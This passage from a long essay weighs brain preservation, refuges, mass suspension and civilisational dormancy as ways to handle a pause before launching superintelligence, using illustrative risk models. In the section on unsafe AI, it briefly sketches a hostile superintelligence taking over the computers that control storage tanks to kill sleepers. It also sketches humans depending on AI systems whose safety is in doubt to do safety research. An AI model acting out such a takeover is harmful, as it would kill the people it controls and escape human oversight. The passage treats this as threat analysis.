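A harder problem is that one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate they would wake up in. Sauchelli suggests that egoists would look for ways to have more effect, such as voting for climate policies and supporting them in public. But an egoist could leave that work to others and wake in the same climate. Fear of a bad reputation would give them a reason to act only if later people keep records and use them to decide whom to revive.

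The selfish reason is also weak at today's odds. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 25% chance of waking in a century and discounts the future by 3% a year. A benefit at that time is then worth slightly more than 1% of the same benefit now. That is still more than a pure egoist with no prospect of revival would value it, which is not at all.

The argument fits climate change better than superintelligence. An executive who expects to launch a superintelligence within ten years already has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it would kill him too. Preservation could instead ease his fear of dying before the benefits arrive, which is Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument.

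### Who would sign up

The chance q in the model is an average over everyone who dies, so it depends on how many of them enter storage. The physicians' 25% estimate was for a patient whose preservation had gone perfectly. As an illustration, if only 6% of people chose preservation and each then had a 25% chance of revival, q would be 1.5%, and the best wait would lengthen by about eight weeks.

Far fewer people have arranged cryopreservation than polls suggest. Cryonics organisations have stored hundreds of people and enrolled thousands, while about 62 million people die each year. Andy McKenzie, who worked with Zeleznikow-Johnston on both surveys, cites one poll in which about 6% of people had decided on cryopreservation and another in which about 20% could imagine choosing it. Polls therefore seem to be a poor guide to what people will do.

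Money is part of the explanation. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, 60% of respondents named cost as one of the most important considerations in choosing a provider. When asked about the most significant risks to revival, 48% chose the company going out of business, 47% chose revival being too expensive, and only 25% chose the crudeness of current methods. If these respondents are typical, a trustworthy institution might attract more people than a better cryoprotectant would.

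But cost can't be the only reason. McKenzie found a provider in Oregon that charged $1,000 to keep a brain in liquid fixative. With the fees for a local funeral director or pathologist, he estimated the total at $3,000 to $10,000, about what an ordinary American funeral costs.

Bostrom sees formidable social obstacles to preserving the dying. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades, yet hardly anyone has used them. One reason he gives is that suspension interrupts a person's social life. The model leaves out the effect of this on patients, who may not want to be revived among strangers, and on families, who lose a parent today even if they expect the parent to be revived in 2125.

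### Preserving everyone

Some writers want to offer preservation to everyone who dies. Merkle (2014) estimated what that would take in *How to Cryopreserve Everyone*, an article in the magazine of Alcor, an American cryonics organisation with an interest in the answer. He describes the procedure's costs as rough guesses.

His plan depends on large tanks, which cost less to cool per person because a tank's volume grows with the cube of its width, while the surface through which heat leaks grows only with the square. The gas industry already builds tanks large enough. A sphere with a radius of 30 metres would hold 5.5 million heads, and filling it with liquid nitrogen would cost about $11 million. Ten of these tanks a year would be enough for the 55 million people then dying annually. Merkle put the price of a tank at $150 million to $200 million, or roughly $30 a head, and the upkeep at about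 $1 a head each year.

The procedure would cost much more than storage. Merkle imagined a team of up to three people who would pump cryoprotectant into the brain near the place of death, remove the head and pack it in dry ice for shipping. He guessed that this would cost $1,350 if teams did it millions of times a year. He put the total, including storage, at less than $1,500 a person, compared with the $80,000 that Alcor charged at the time. Preserving 55 million people a year would cost about $83 billion.

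The storage estimate is more believable because it is based on tanks that engineers have built. The procedure is much more doubtful because preservation has to start so soon after the heart stops. Merkle expects that a society that accepted cryopreservation would let dying patients choose when to undergo it, but many people would still die suddenly or alone. A cheap service for everyone would lead more people to sign up but lower the average quality of preservation, and nobody knows what q would be after both changes.

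Merkle doubts that enough people will sign up unless a large organisation with centralised control adopts cryonics for all its members. A government could do this. In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) gives a formal argument for such policies based on a general duty to benefit others, and argues that respect for autonomy counts in their favour.

### If revival needs superintelligence

Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks it odd to believe both that superintelligence will soon have almost unlimited power over biology and that it could not restore a well-preserved brain. He expects running a copy of such a brain on a computer to be easier than reversing ageing in a living body. If he is right, people with the highest hopes for superintelligence should also be the most confident that revival will work.

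This reply is good but incomplete. No amount of intelligence can recover a memory if the structure that held it is gone. Some less powerful systems might also cure cancer without being able to repair or copy a brain. Someone who expects such systems soon still has a reason to hurry, even if the dying can be preserved.

If revival does depend on superintelligence, preservation can support a pause but not a permanent ban. In Bostrom's simplest model, never launching superintelligence offers 40 years of life, and the highest acceptable risk from launching is about 97%. If people had a chance q of revival and a very long life by some other route, never launching would offer 40 + 1,400q years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 97% minus q. That would be 72% when q is 25% and 7% when q is 90% (illustrative calculations). If there is no other route, never launching still offers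 only 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk stays at about 97% however good the preservation is.

### When the stores fail

A catastrophe could destroy the people in storage along with everyone else. The model already assumes that a failed launch would do this, which is why a higher q always justifies more caution. Other disasters shorten the best wait. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year to both the living and the stored, the best wait at a q of 90% falls from 41 years to 32. The best wait for humanity's survival, with the same hazard and rate of progress, is 38 years. Near-certain revival would therefore remove most of the conflict between the interests of existing people and those of future generations.

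The stores can also fail while civilisation survives, through bankruptcy, neglect or a local war. Reliable storage matters most when the preservation itself is good. Suppose each stored person has a 1% chance of being lost each year, and q now means the chance of revival if storage lasts. The best wait then drops from 41 years to about 23 if q is 90%, but only from 12.4 years to 12.0 if q is 25% (illustrative calculations).

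Supporters of Nectome's method reply that a fixed brain could survive a power failure or the end of the company, because it would stay preserved at temperatures found naturally in Arctic permafrost. Permafrost is usually much warmer than the −35 °C that Nectome's method would otherwise use. But some evidence supports storage without deep cold. McKenzie cites studies in which brain tissue kept its fine cellular detail, including the shape of neurons, after 50 to 80 years in formaldehyde solution, though he acknowledges that many of the molecules change.

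### Cheap insurance

Like insurance, preservation could make people careless. Someone who believed the stores would outlast a disaster might accept a riskier launch or a more dangerous confrontation between states. A government might spend less on finding cures if it could offer patients preservation instead.

Preservation could also weaken the pressure to end a pause. In the extended model, once q is above about 97%, people should wait for ever, because each death is then so small a loss that any remaining risk justifies another year's delay. Bostrom found that even people who had stopped dying would eventually want to launch if life afterwards would be much better, they were somewhat impatient, and safety kept improving. But the officials who control the date may be comfortable as they are, and the people who would gain most from a launch would be in storage, unable to vote. Such a society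 could drift into the permanent stagnation described at the start.

McKenzie finds it plausible that people with a personal stake in the future would behave better. He leaves this effect out of his case for funding preservation because the indirect consequences are too complicated to estimate. Zeleznikow-Johnston's and Sauchelli's arguments both depend on such consequences.

### Better uses for the money

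McKenzie argues instead that preservation could be a cheap way to give people more life. He supposes that a procedure costs $10,000 and that a revived person would gain 10,000 *quality-adjusted life years* (years of life weighted by how good they are). If revival were certain, each of these years would cost $1. If the chance of revival were 1%, each expected year would cost $100, which is about what he estimates it costs to gain one by preventing malaria with bed nets.

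The 1% is only an example, and McKenzie says he has no idea how anyone arrives at such probabilities. The figure of 10,000 years has even less support. If revived people lived another 100 good years, the cost at 1% odds would be $10,000 per year of life, a hundred times as much as for bed nets.

Some utilitarians object that a future society able to revive people could also create new people who would be just as happy. If resources limited the population, each revived person would take the place of someone else. McKenzie answers that people are not interchangeable, because those who die lose what they wanted to go on living for and leave others to grieve. His case is therefore strongest on the person-affecting view.

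But direct work on existential risk may be the better investment even on that view. One of McKenzie's readers considered a project that lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125 to $1,250 each if the project cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A $10,000 preservation with a 25% chance of success costs $40,000 for each person revived, or $6,000 at Merkle's price of $1,500.

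A reply in the same discussion conceded that extra money would do more good in a project like this than through the direct effects of preservation, but nobody has shown that such a project exists at that price. The comparison also assumes that the people the project saves would live as long as people revived from storage, which is doubtful unless the danger came from superintelligence and a safe version followed.

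On Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument, preservation might itself reduce the risk from AI, a benefit that these sums leave out. Suppose, very generously, that governments set the launch date by the extended model and preserved everyone who died during the wait at $1,500 each, with a 25% chance of revival. Over 12.4 years they would spend about $1.15 trillion. The risk at launch would fall by five percentage points, so each 0.01 point would cost roughly $2.2 billion. That is more than twice the top of the reader's range, although well over 100 million people would also be revived if the launch went well (illustrative calculations).

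Research on brain preservation would cost far less than preserving everyone. McKenzie estimates that fewer than ten people worldwide study it full time as a way to prevent death. A modest programme could test whether a preserved brain still holds a readable memory and how fast its structure degrades in cheap storage. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks for a negligible fraction of what investors give Anthropic and OpenAI. The research would be worth that much even if it showed that preservation fails, because people could then stop counting on it.

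Extending lives would also make delay less harmful and, unlike preservation, wouldn't require anyone to die first. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that experiments on extending the lives of middle-aged mice could lower the risk from AI by making people less desperate for quick cures. He works part time for LEVF, the organisation behind the experiments. In an illustrative calculation using Bostrom's model, halving the death rate would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 15, compared with 17 for a 50% chance of revival. Bostrom expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily than cryonics, but notes that progress has so far been slow.

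## Suspending a reserve or most of the population

Unlike brain preservation, suspension would involve healthy people, and planners might use it on two very different scales. A few hundred suspended people could form a reserve from which humanity might recover after a catastrophe. Suspending most of the population would be meant to make a catastrophe less likely or to get everyone past it. Neither is possible yet, but researchers have studied in some detail reserves whose members stay awake.

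### Refuges

A refuge is a place designed to outlast a global catastrophe and help people recover from it. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, Jebari (2014) argues for refuges from an engineering principle. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they haven't foreseen, so they add barriers that limit the damage whatever the cause. Jebari proposes a set of remote underground shelters as such a barrier.

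He would keep the shelters occupied at all times, because if people went in only when trouble started, one of them might already carry a germ that spreads before it causes symptoms. Each shelter would hold about 150 people, because that is a common estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Most would be aged 18 to 40, and a lottery like the one for American jury duty would choose them. They would spend a few weeks in quarantine before entering, and a new crew would replace them every year or so. Indoor farms, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor would support them for decades if they had to stay.

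Jebari compares the cost of a shelter to that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and costs $2 billion. Even a shelter ten times as expensive would be far cheaper than a colony of 80 people on the Moon, which he very roughly estimates would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run.

In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) treat complete independence from the Earth's surface as the ideal. An underground refuge would then have to make its own food and get rid of its own heat, or the people inside would slowly overheat. It would also need a way to monitor the outside world so that its occupants know when to leave.

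Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more sceptical. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then aid recovery in a way that nobody outside could. He points out that partial refuges already exist. Submarine crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for over 90 days, Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure.

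He then goes through the proposed catastrophes and finds few that meet all three conditions. Beckstead did not discuss suspended crews, so the last column of the table is an inference from his reasoning.

| Catastrophe | What a refuge would achieve, according to Beckstead | What suspension might change |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Nothing, because the people inside would die too | Nothing |
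| Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people survive elsewhere | Nothing |
| Climate change, a nearby supernova | Little, because the damage lasts too long | A longer stay, if the damage ever heals |
| Cobalt bombs | Conceivably the only survivors, though the scenario is very unlikely | Decades of waiting on less food |
| Engineered pandemic | Conceivably the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced society | Little, because isolation gives the protection |
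| Food crisis after an impact, an eruption or a nuclear war | A secret food store that nobody fights over | Food that lasts longer |
| Social collapse | A group that has food, tools and skills in one place | People with rare skills who don't age |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon whose casing turns into long-lived radioactive fallout. No one is publicly known to have built one. Suspension would be unusually well suited to surviving such a bomb, because the danger fades on a known schedule. Cobalt-60 loses half of its radioactivity every 5.26 years. Jebari expects radiation to stay at lethal levels for 60 years, after which about 1/2,700 of the original radioactivity would remain.

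*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* similarly describes earlier research as finding that most catastrophes are too small or too large for a refuge to matter. It includes converted nuclear submarines among the cheapest options.

The survival formula can roughly estimate a refuge's value. Suppose a refuge would let humanity recover from one in ten of the background catastrophes in the earlier worked example. The yearly hazard would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the dangerous step would rise from 93.6% to 94.0%. If the refuge cost $20 billion, excluding running costs, each 0.01 percentage point gained would cost about $450 million. If it helped in only one catastrophe in a hundred, each 0.01 point would cost about $4.6 billion. Beckstead expects ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production to do more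 good, and on these figures he is probably right unless refuges help in many more cases than he found.

### What sleepers or embryos would add

Suspension would be most useful once a catastrophe has begun and the refuge is sealed, because the people inside may then have to stay for decades. Before that, a new crew can arrive every year. Jebari worries about how such long confinement would affect the occupants. The crew of Biosphere 2, a sealed dome, suffered from depression and split into factions while living on short rations and falling oxygen levels. He also expects some occupants to want to leave for the sake of relatives on the surface, and suggests requiring a majority vote to open the door.

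People in torpor would not quarrel, and they would eat less. Lantin estimates that hibernating astronauts might need only 30–50% of their normal food and water. As an illustration, if 100 of Jebari's 150 people slept on 40% rations while 50 stayed awake, ten years' food would last almost 17 years. The farms would also need less light and so produce less heat to remove. Lantin's estimate assumes that cooling the body by 10 °F (5.6 °C) would cut its metabolic rate by 50–70%. By the rule of thumb for cooled patients, that much cooling lowers the rate by only about 40%, so to reach Lantin's figure the body would also have to suppress its own metabolism, as a hibernating animal does.

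Cryopreserved people, if anyone could revive them, would leave the shelter no older than when they entered, with the same skills. A crew that stayed awake, aged 18 to 40 at the start, would be 48 to 70 after 30 years inside, and repopulation would then depend on the children born in the shelter. The sleepers would also have been inside before any new germ appeared, which is what Jebari's rotating crews are meant to ensure.

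But sleepers can't repair a pump, so a shelter with 50 people awake and 100 asleep has fewer workers than one with 150 awake. If the 50 die, the 100 will soon die too. Long sleep would also remove one of the advantages Jebari sees in rotation, which is that the designers could learn from each year's crew what makes people in a shelter depressed or hostile before anyone's life depended on it.

Stored embryos are the only part of such a reserve that exists today. Jebari proposes keeping many fertilised eggs in the shelter to increase the genetic diversity of a small group, which would cost very little. Women in the crew could carry them to term. Beckstead mentions an American company, Vivos, that planned a "Cryovault" of sperm and eggs for its private bunkers.

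In an article for Next Nature, Matthew Edwards proposes replacing some of the adult crew with frozen embryos for longer disasters, and the whole crew for the longest. Artificial wombs would gestate the embryos, and androids would raise the children. He thinks a deep bunker could hold embryos for perhaps a century, as long as its power and refrigeration lasted. He would keep others in orbit, possibly around Mars, for thousands or millions of years.

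No device can take a human embryo from its first days to birth, and the ones Edwards cites support very premature animals. A machine that could raise a child without any adults is even further off. Edwards also dismisses space colonies partly because of the radiation, but radiation would damage frozen embryos too, and frozen cells can't repair themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sending DNA From Earth’s 6.7 Million Species to the Moon* describes a related plan to store genetic material in a lava tube on the Moon.

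An embryo reserve protects the species but none of the people alive now. Someone who gives moral weight to possible people may value it enormously, but it is worth almost nothing on the person-affecting view.

### How desert plants divide their seeds

Some desert plants live for a single season and keep a reserve of dormant seeds. If all of a plant's seeds sprout after the first rain and a drought follows, its line dies out. If none ever sprout, the seeds gradually die in the soil (Rees, 1994), and the line also dies out. The best share to sprout is therefore somewhere in between, and Cohen (1966) calculated it in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*.

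In the simplest version of his model, each year is good with probability p and bad otherwise. A seed that sprouts produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year with probability s. If a share g of the seeds sprout, the number of seeds changes by these factors:

good year: s(1 - g) + Y·g

bad year: s(1 - g)

Because growth compounds, a single year with a factor of zero ends the line however good the other years were. The long-run growth factor per year is therefore a product, in which each kind of year counts as often as it occurs:

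W = [s(1 - g) + Y·g]^p × [s(1 - g)]^(1-p)

Letting slightly more seeds sprout raises growth in good years and lowers it in bad ones. The two effects balance when

p(Y - s) / [s(1 - g) + Y·g] = (1 - p) / (1 - g)

and solving for g gives the best share to sprout:

g* = p - (1 - p)s/(Y - s)

When Y is large, the last term almost disappears and the best share is close to p, the chance of a good year.

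Suppose that nine years in ten are good, each seed that sprouts in a good year yields five, and dormant seeds have a 90% chance of surviving the year. Then g* is about 0.88, so about 12% of the seeds should stay dormant. The line grows by a factor of 4.5 in a good year, shrinks to 11% of its size in a bad one, and grows about threefold a year in the long run. If every seed sprouted, the average yield would rise from about 4.1 seeds to 4.5, but the line would have only a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. If half stayed dormant, the line would survive but grow by a factor of only about 2.4 a year.

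Field studies support the general idea. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, studied a small desert plantain at sites in Arizona and California. From old rainfall records they calculated that about 78% of the seeds should sprout at Florence, the wettest site, and only 10% at Sentinel, one of the driest. Over four years, an average of about 68% sprouted at Florence and 29% at Sentinel. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* reports the same pattern across species in 21 years of data. Species whose success varies most from year to year keep more of their seeds dormant.

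The share of seeds that sprouted varied from year to year, however. At Sentinel, none sprouted in one of the four years and 97% sprouted in another, a wet El Niño year. Clauss and Venable found that water and the date within the season both affect how many seeds sprout. In the terms used for pauses, the plants have an exit condition that depends on evidence, although a wet month doesn't guarantee a wet season.

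*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* applies Cohen's model to disasters that strike at random but last for a typical number of years. Against such a threat, even a simple clock would help sleepers decide when to wake.

### Why people are not seeds

Cohen's formula maximises the number of descendants, so it treats seeds as interchangeable. A plant that loses 89% of its seeds in a drought recovers within a couple of good years. Losing the same share of people would mean about seven billion deaths, which later births would not make up for.

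Applying the formula to people gives strange results. As an illustration, suppose that the population grows by 1% a year, a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1% would kill everyone awake, and sleepers are perfectly safe. Under the formula, 10% of people, or about 800 million, should then be asleep. If the population stopped growing, everyone should be asleep, because the formula counts being awake as valuable only for producing more people. It also leaves out caretakers, because it was made for seeds, which don't need them.

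Cohen's formula averages over many good and bad years, but a catastrophe that killed the reserve along with everyone else would leave no later years to average over. Even for plants, growing fastest in the long run is a different aim from having the best chance of never dying out, as the title of *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* indicates. In the example above, three bad years in a row would reduce 1,000 seeds to about one if 12% stayed dormant each year, but to about 91 if half did. Anyone who cares mainly about survival should therefore keep a larger reserve than the formula recommends.

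Unlike seeds, which can only wait for rain, people can also change the odds by building defences, finding asteroids and studying dangerous technologies. People who are suspended can't do this work.

### The case for suspending almost everyone

*Realistic underground shelters for long time hibernation for mainly humans*, a question on a website for scientific speculation, asks how to keep two million people asleep in caves for 5,000 to 10,000 years, with some waking in turn to maintain the equipment and guard the entrance. As an illustration, if accidents killed 0.1% of them each year, about 13,500 would be alive after 5,000 years.

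Anyone arguing for suspending most of humanity has no earlier case to build on, but could make a fairly strong one. If 99% of people slept, far fewer would be left to design viruses, build weapons or finance reckless companies. The 80 million still awake, slightly fewer than the population of Germany, would use little fuel and land, and stocks would last much longer. If the world's stores held enough food to feed everyone for four months, they could feed 80 million people for 33 years if nothing spoiled and the sleepers needed none. If the sleepers were in torpor and needed a quarter of their normal energy, as hibernating bears do, the same stores would last only about 15 months.

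Suspension could also answer the main person-affecting objection to a long pause, which is that many people would die before it ended and miss the benefits that follow. At the present rate, about 2.9 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the 46-year wait in the worked example. People whose ageing had stopped would not die of old age, so the delay would no longer deprive them of those benefits.

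Families could be suspended for the same years and wake together. Brain preservation would separate the dying from relatives who are still living, and a refuge has too few places for most people.

Suspension would also prevent companies from secretly breaking an agreement to pause development, since their staff couldn't resume work while in storage.

### What happens to the chance of survival

The case for suspension depends on how much it would slow the danger compared with how much it would slow the work on removing it. In the worked example, the risk starts at 20%, progress cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best wait is then 46 years, which gives a 94% chance of survival.

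Suppose that 99% of people are suspended and safety progress falls tenfold, to 0.5% a year, while the background hazard stays the same. The best wait is then about 36 years, and the chance of survival is about 80%. Taking the step immediately also gives 80%, so suspending people and waiting gains almost nothing.

If the background hazard falls tenfold as well, the chance of survival returns to 94%, but the best wait grows to about 464 years. Putting the best wait back into the survival formula shows why:

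S* = [p0(1 + r/h)]^(-h/r) / (1 + h/r)

The chance that the wait ends well depends on the hazard h and the rate of progress r only through their ratio. Reducing both by the same factor lengthens the wait without changing that chance. Mass suspension therefore improves humanity's chances only if it reduces the background hazard by a larger factor than it reduces safety progress.

The table gives illustrative results for several combinations. The last column shows how many sleepers would die during the wait at a death rate of 0.1% a year.

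| Effect of suspension | Best wait | Chance of surviving wait and step | Sleepers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sleeps | 46 years | 94% | None |
| Progress falls tenfold, hazard unchanged | 36 years | 80% | 4% |
| Progress falls tenfold, hazard halves | 158 years | 84% | 15% |
| Both fall tenfold | 464 years | 94% | 37% |
| Progress halves, hazard falls tenfold | 157 years | 98% | 14% |
| Progress unchanged, hazard falls tenfold | 92 years | 99% | 9% |

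The results at the bottom are much better than those of an ordinary pause, and would be possible if nearly everyone whose work reduces the danger stayed awake. There are few specialists in AI safety, so keeping them all awake would be easy. But these specialists also need power stations, chip factories, hospitals, schools for their successors and people to grow their food. Each awake person would also have 99 sleepers to look after. If each sleeper needed ten minutes of care a day, that would take 16 and a half hours, so machines would have to do most of it.

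It is also doubtful that the background hazard would fall tenfold. Few of the suspended people would have been building anything dangerous, and it takes only a few people to make a virus. Stopping those few while everyone else stays awake would be an ordinary pause. Nuclear warheads would still work, and natural disasters would be as frequent as before. Jebari counts humanity's large numbers and wide distribution as a safety margin, since few disasters could reach everybody. Mass suspension would remove much of that margin. A disease or famine that civilisation could survive today might kill so many of the 80 million that nobody would be left to run the stores of suspended people.

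### Losses in storage

A yearly storage loss of 0.1% would kill about 37% of the sleepers, or 2.9 billion people, over 464 years. About as many would die of ordinary causes in the 46-year pause with everyone awake. Unless storage were much safer, the claim that nobody dies while asleep would be badly wrong. With a loss of 0.01% a year, under 5% of the sleepers would die.

If each person's chance of survival were independent of the others', a family of four would have only a 16% chance of all waking. Keeping families in the same building would help if most losses came from fires or power failures, because family members would then usually survive or die together.

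These losses also create a conflict over when to stop waiting. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, the caretakers should wait 464 years. But each sleeper faces a total risk of 0.11% a year instead of 0.01%, because the storage loss adds to the background hazard. The best wait for the sleepers' own survival is only about 21 years, which raises their chance of surviving from 80% with no wait to 80.1% (illustrative calculations).

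Entering and leaving suspension would add risks. If each person had a 1% chance of dying in the process, 79 million people would die, more than now die from all causes in a year. Filling the stores within ten years would mean suspending about 2.2 million people a day, nearly 13 times the number who die each day, so suspension on that scale could not be a response to a sudden emergency.

Rothblatt and colleagues suggest that waiting at cryogenic temperatures would help in many cases "regardless of what the threat is". But its usefulness depends heavily on the threat, as the examples of an impact winter, a pandemic and unsafe AI show.

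### An impact winter

The dark years after an asteroid impact are the best case for suspending large numbers of people, because the darkness ends without anyone having to research a solution. The main problem is food, and people in torpor need less of it.

Suppose that harvests had been just enough for everyone and then fell to half of normal. If people in torpor needed a quarter of their usual food, the harvest would feed the whole population with two-thirds of it asleep at any time. People could sleep in shifts, with everyone hibernating for eight months of each year, slightly longer than a black bear does. Each person would have to gain about 12 kilograms of fat before each sleep, but would not need a feeding tube. If harvests fell to 30% of normal, about 93% of people would have to be asleep at any time, and below 25% even universal torpor would not be enough without stored food (illustrative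 calculations).

Sleeping in shifts would avoid many of the problems of mass suspension. No small group would have to stay awake for centuries, families could share a shift, and people would keep their skills. Shifts would still require a safe way to put people into torpor, which nobody has, and somewhere warm enough to house billions of sleepers.

A small reserve would matter less. Beckstead notes that our ancestors survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, and that grain stores, livestock and fisheries would feed some people today. He thinks extinction may be extremely unlikely in such a crisis. A refuge would make a difference if survivors fought over food until too little was left for anyone, and found every store except the refuge's. Emergency food production could save many more people than a refuge, without suspending anyone.

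### A pandemic

Isolation protects people from an infection whether or not they are asleep. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2023) studied places that kept COVID-19 out for long periods. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), they found that China and Western Australia were both successful refuges during the first two years. Western Australia is remote and thinly populated, but China has more than a billion people and many land borders, so a refuge evidently doesn't have to be a bunker or a distant island. People in both places also continued their ordinary work, which a sleeping population could not do.

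Mass suspension would slow an outbreak by removing people who could catch and pass on the disease. For example, if each infected person would normally infect five others, and contacts fell in proportion to the number of people awake, the outbreak would shrink once more than 80% of the population was suspended. Staying at home has a similar effect, and people can stop doing it within a day.

People in torpor could still catch the disease, because cold weakens the immune system and caretakers could carry the infection in. Cryopreservation would stop the disease in a sleeper's body, but it would also preserve the germ, just as laboratories store viruses by freezing them. Someone who entered storage infected but without symptoms could wake a century later and restart the pandemic, so every sleeper would need the quarantine that Jebari requires for his crews.

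Sleepers would also wake without immunity. If the disease was still circulating, they would need a vaccine that only people who had stayed awake could have developed and tested. New Zealand similarly depended on vaccine trials in countries where the virus was spreading.

The case for a small awake reserve is stronger here than in an impact winter. Beckstead doubts that even an engineered germ would kill everyone outside a refuge, because someone would have to make a special effort to infect the most isolated peoples. But he allows that a well-stocked refuge might contain the only survivors able to rebuild an industrial society. He cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that modern technology grew out of a particular scientific culture and might never have appeared without it. Suspended scientists and engineers could carry their knowledge past the lifetime of an awake crew, although the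 crew could teach much of it to their children.

### Unsafe AI

Suspending the developers of a superintelligence would amount to a pause. Suspending other people as well would add little protection, and many of them, if left awake, might have protested, voted for a ban or joined the research.

Once a hostile superintelligence existed, sleepers would be even easier targets than the awake people in Beckstead's refuges, because they could not flee or resist. A system that took over the computers controlling their tanks could kill them by turning off the cooling. Even with a month's warning, suspending 2.2 million people a day would cover less than 1% of humanity.

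The favourable results in the table come from cases where safety research continues at nearly its old speed while most people are suspended. AI systems might make this possible by doing the research, as Plan A intends, with few people involved. The caretakers would then depend on the work of the systems whose safety was in doubt, and only 1% of humanity would be awake to check it.

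## A whole civilisation going dormant: the aestivation hypothesis

A civilisation that faces no danger might also go dormant if it expects better conditions later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that old alien civilisations may be inactive because the universe is still too warm for what they want to do. The authors call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after animals that *aestivate*, or sleep through a hot summer. It is the most developed theory of a whole civilisation choosing dormancy.

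They offer it as an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no sign of intelligent life if it exists elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg had argued earlier that one solar system has enough resources to send probes to nearly every other solar system in a large part of the visible universe. A civilisation with a billion years' head start should therefore have reached us. Under the aestivation hypothesis, it may have done so, claimed its territory and gone dormant.

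### Energy goes further in the cold

Sandberg and colleagues assume that almost anything a mature civilisation might want, such as happy minds, knowledge or art, involves processing information. Physics sets a minimum cost for one part of that work. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. This removes disorder, or *entropy*, from the memory, so entropy has to rise somewhere else. If the entropy goes into surroundings at temperature T, erasing one bit takes at least this much energy:

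E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. Physicists call this minimum *Landauer's limit*.

Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at about 3 K. At that temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^22 bits, and at half the temperature it could erase twice as many. The radiation cools exponentially as the universe expands, but not for ever. An accelerating universe has a horizon that gives off faint radiation of its own, at about 2.67 × 10^-30 K, and nothing in space will naturally get colder than that. Dividing today's temperature by the final one gives the gain from waiting:

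3 / (2.67 × 10^-30) ≈ 10^30

Sandberg and colleagues put the wait at about 1.4 trillion years, a hundred times the present age of the universe. By then, the energy in the Earth's mass would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

The lowest temperature also gives the sleepers a point at which to wake. If the universe went on cooling for ever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and they would never wake. The authors call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

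A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running its steps backwards until its memory is clear again. The physicist Charles Bennett described this method, called *reversible computing*, in 1973. But heat and quantum effects still cause occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. A civilisation that used reversible computing would therefore still have to get rid of some entropy.

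### How much waiting would gain

The figure of 10^30 is an upper limit, because a working civilisation warms itself with its own waste heat. Sandberg and colleagues model one that fills a supercluster of galaxies. If it had to use up its ordinary matter within 10^33 years, before the protons might decay, its waste heat would keep it at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. It would then get only about 400,000 times as much computation from each joule as it could today. A design they consider more realistic runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, which would raise the gain to about 300 million times. Both gains are illustrative calculations based on the temperatures in the paper. To get close to 10^30, the civilisation would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit to let the heat escape.

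Even the smallest of these gains could justify a very long wait if waiting had no drawbacks. Sleepers wouldn't experience the time passing, and a civilisation that had already explored the present universe might have little left to do in it.

The sleepers would still have to survive. As in Binder's model, waiting is worthwhile only while their resources gain value at a faster rate than their chance of survival falls. On the paper's figures, cooling makes a joule about 5% more useful every billion years, so the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to stay below about 1 in 20 billion (an illustrative calculation). Humanity could not show that it meets this standard, since the lowest upper limit its history puts on the yearly chance of natural extinction is 1 in 870,000. Sandberg and colleagues agree that aestivation makes sense only for a civilisation that has already dealt with the urgent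 threats to its survival.

### Six assumptions

| Assumption | How well it stands, according to its authors |
|---|---|
| Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity | Plausible, because many planets formed before the Earth |
| They can spread over large volumes of space | Likely, given Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier calculations |
| They have solved their coordination problems | Hard to judge |
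| They can keep control of their territory against others | Hard to judge |
| At least some mature civilisations choose to aestivate | Likely, given the size of the gain |
| Dormancy is largely invisible | Essential for explaining the empty sky, and partly testable |

Coordination matters because some members will be less patient than others, and a faction that woke early could use energy that everyone else was saving. Sandberg and colleagues therefore imagine something like what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a civilisation with a single highest level of decision-making that can settle its internal conflicts. They argue that civilisations without such coordination may tend to destroy themselves with their own technology, so most old civilisations would be well coordinated. This is possible, but they can check it only against our own civilisation, and they describe that evidence as anecdotal.

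The aestivation hypothesis also requires every civilisation we could see to stay quiet, since a single active one would break the silence. "That is not dead which can eternal lie" argues that one early civilisation could enforce quiet throughout its territory. If that territory were large enough and included us, the whole sky would look empty to us.

### What stays awake

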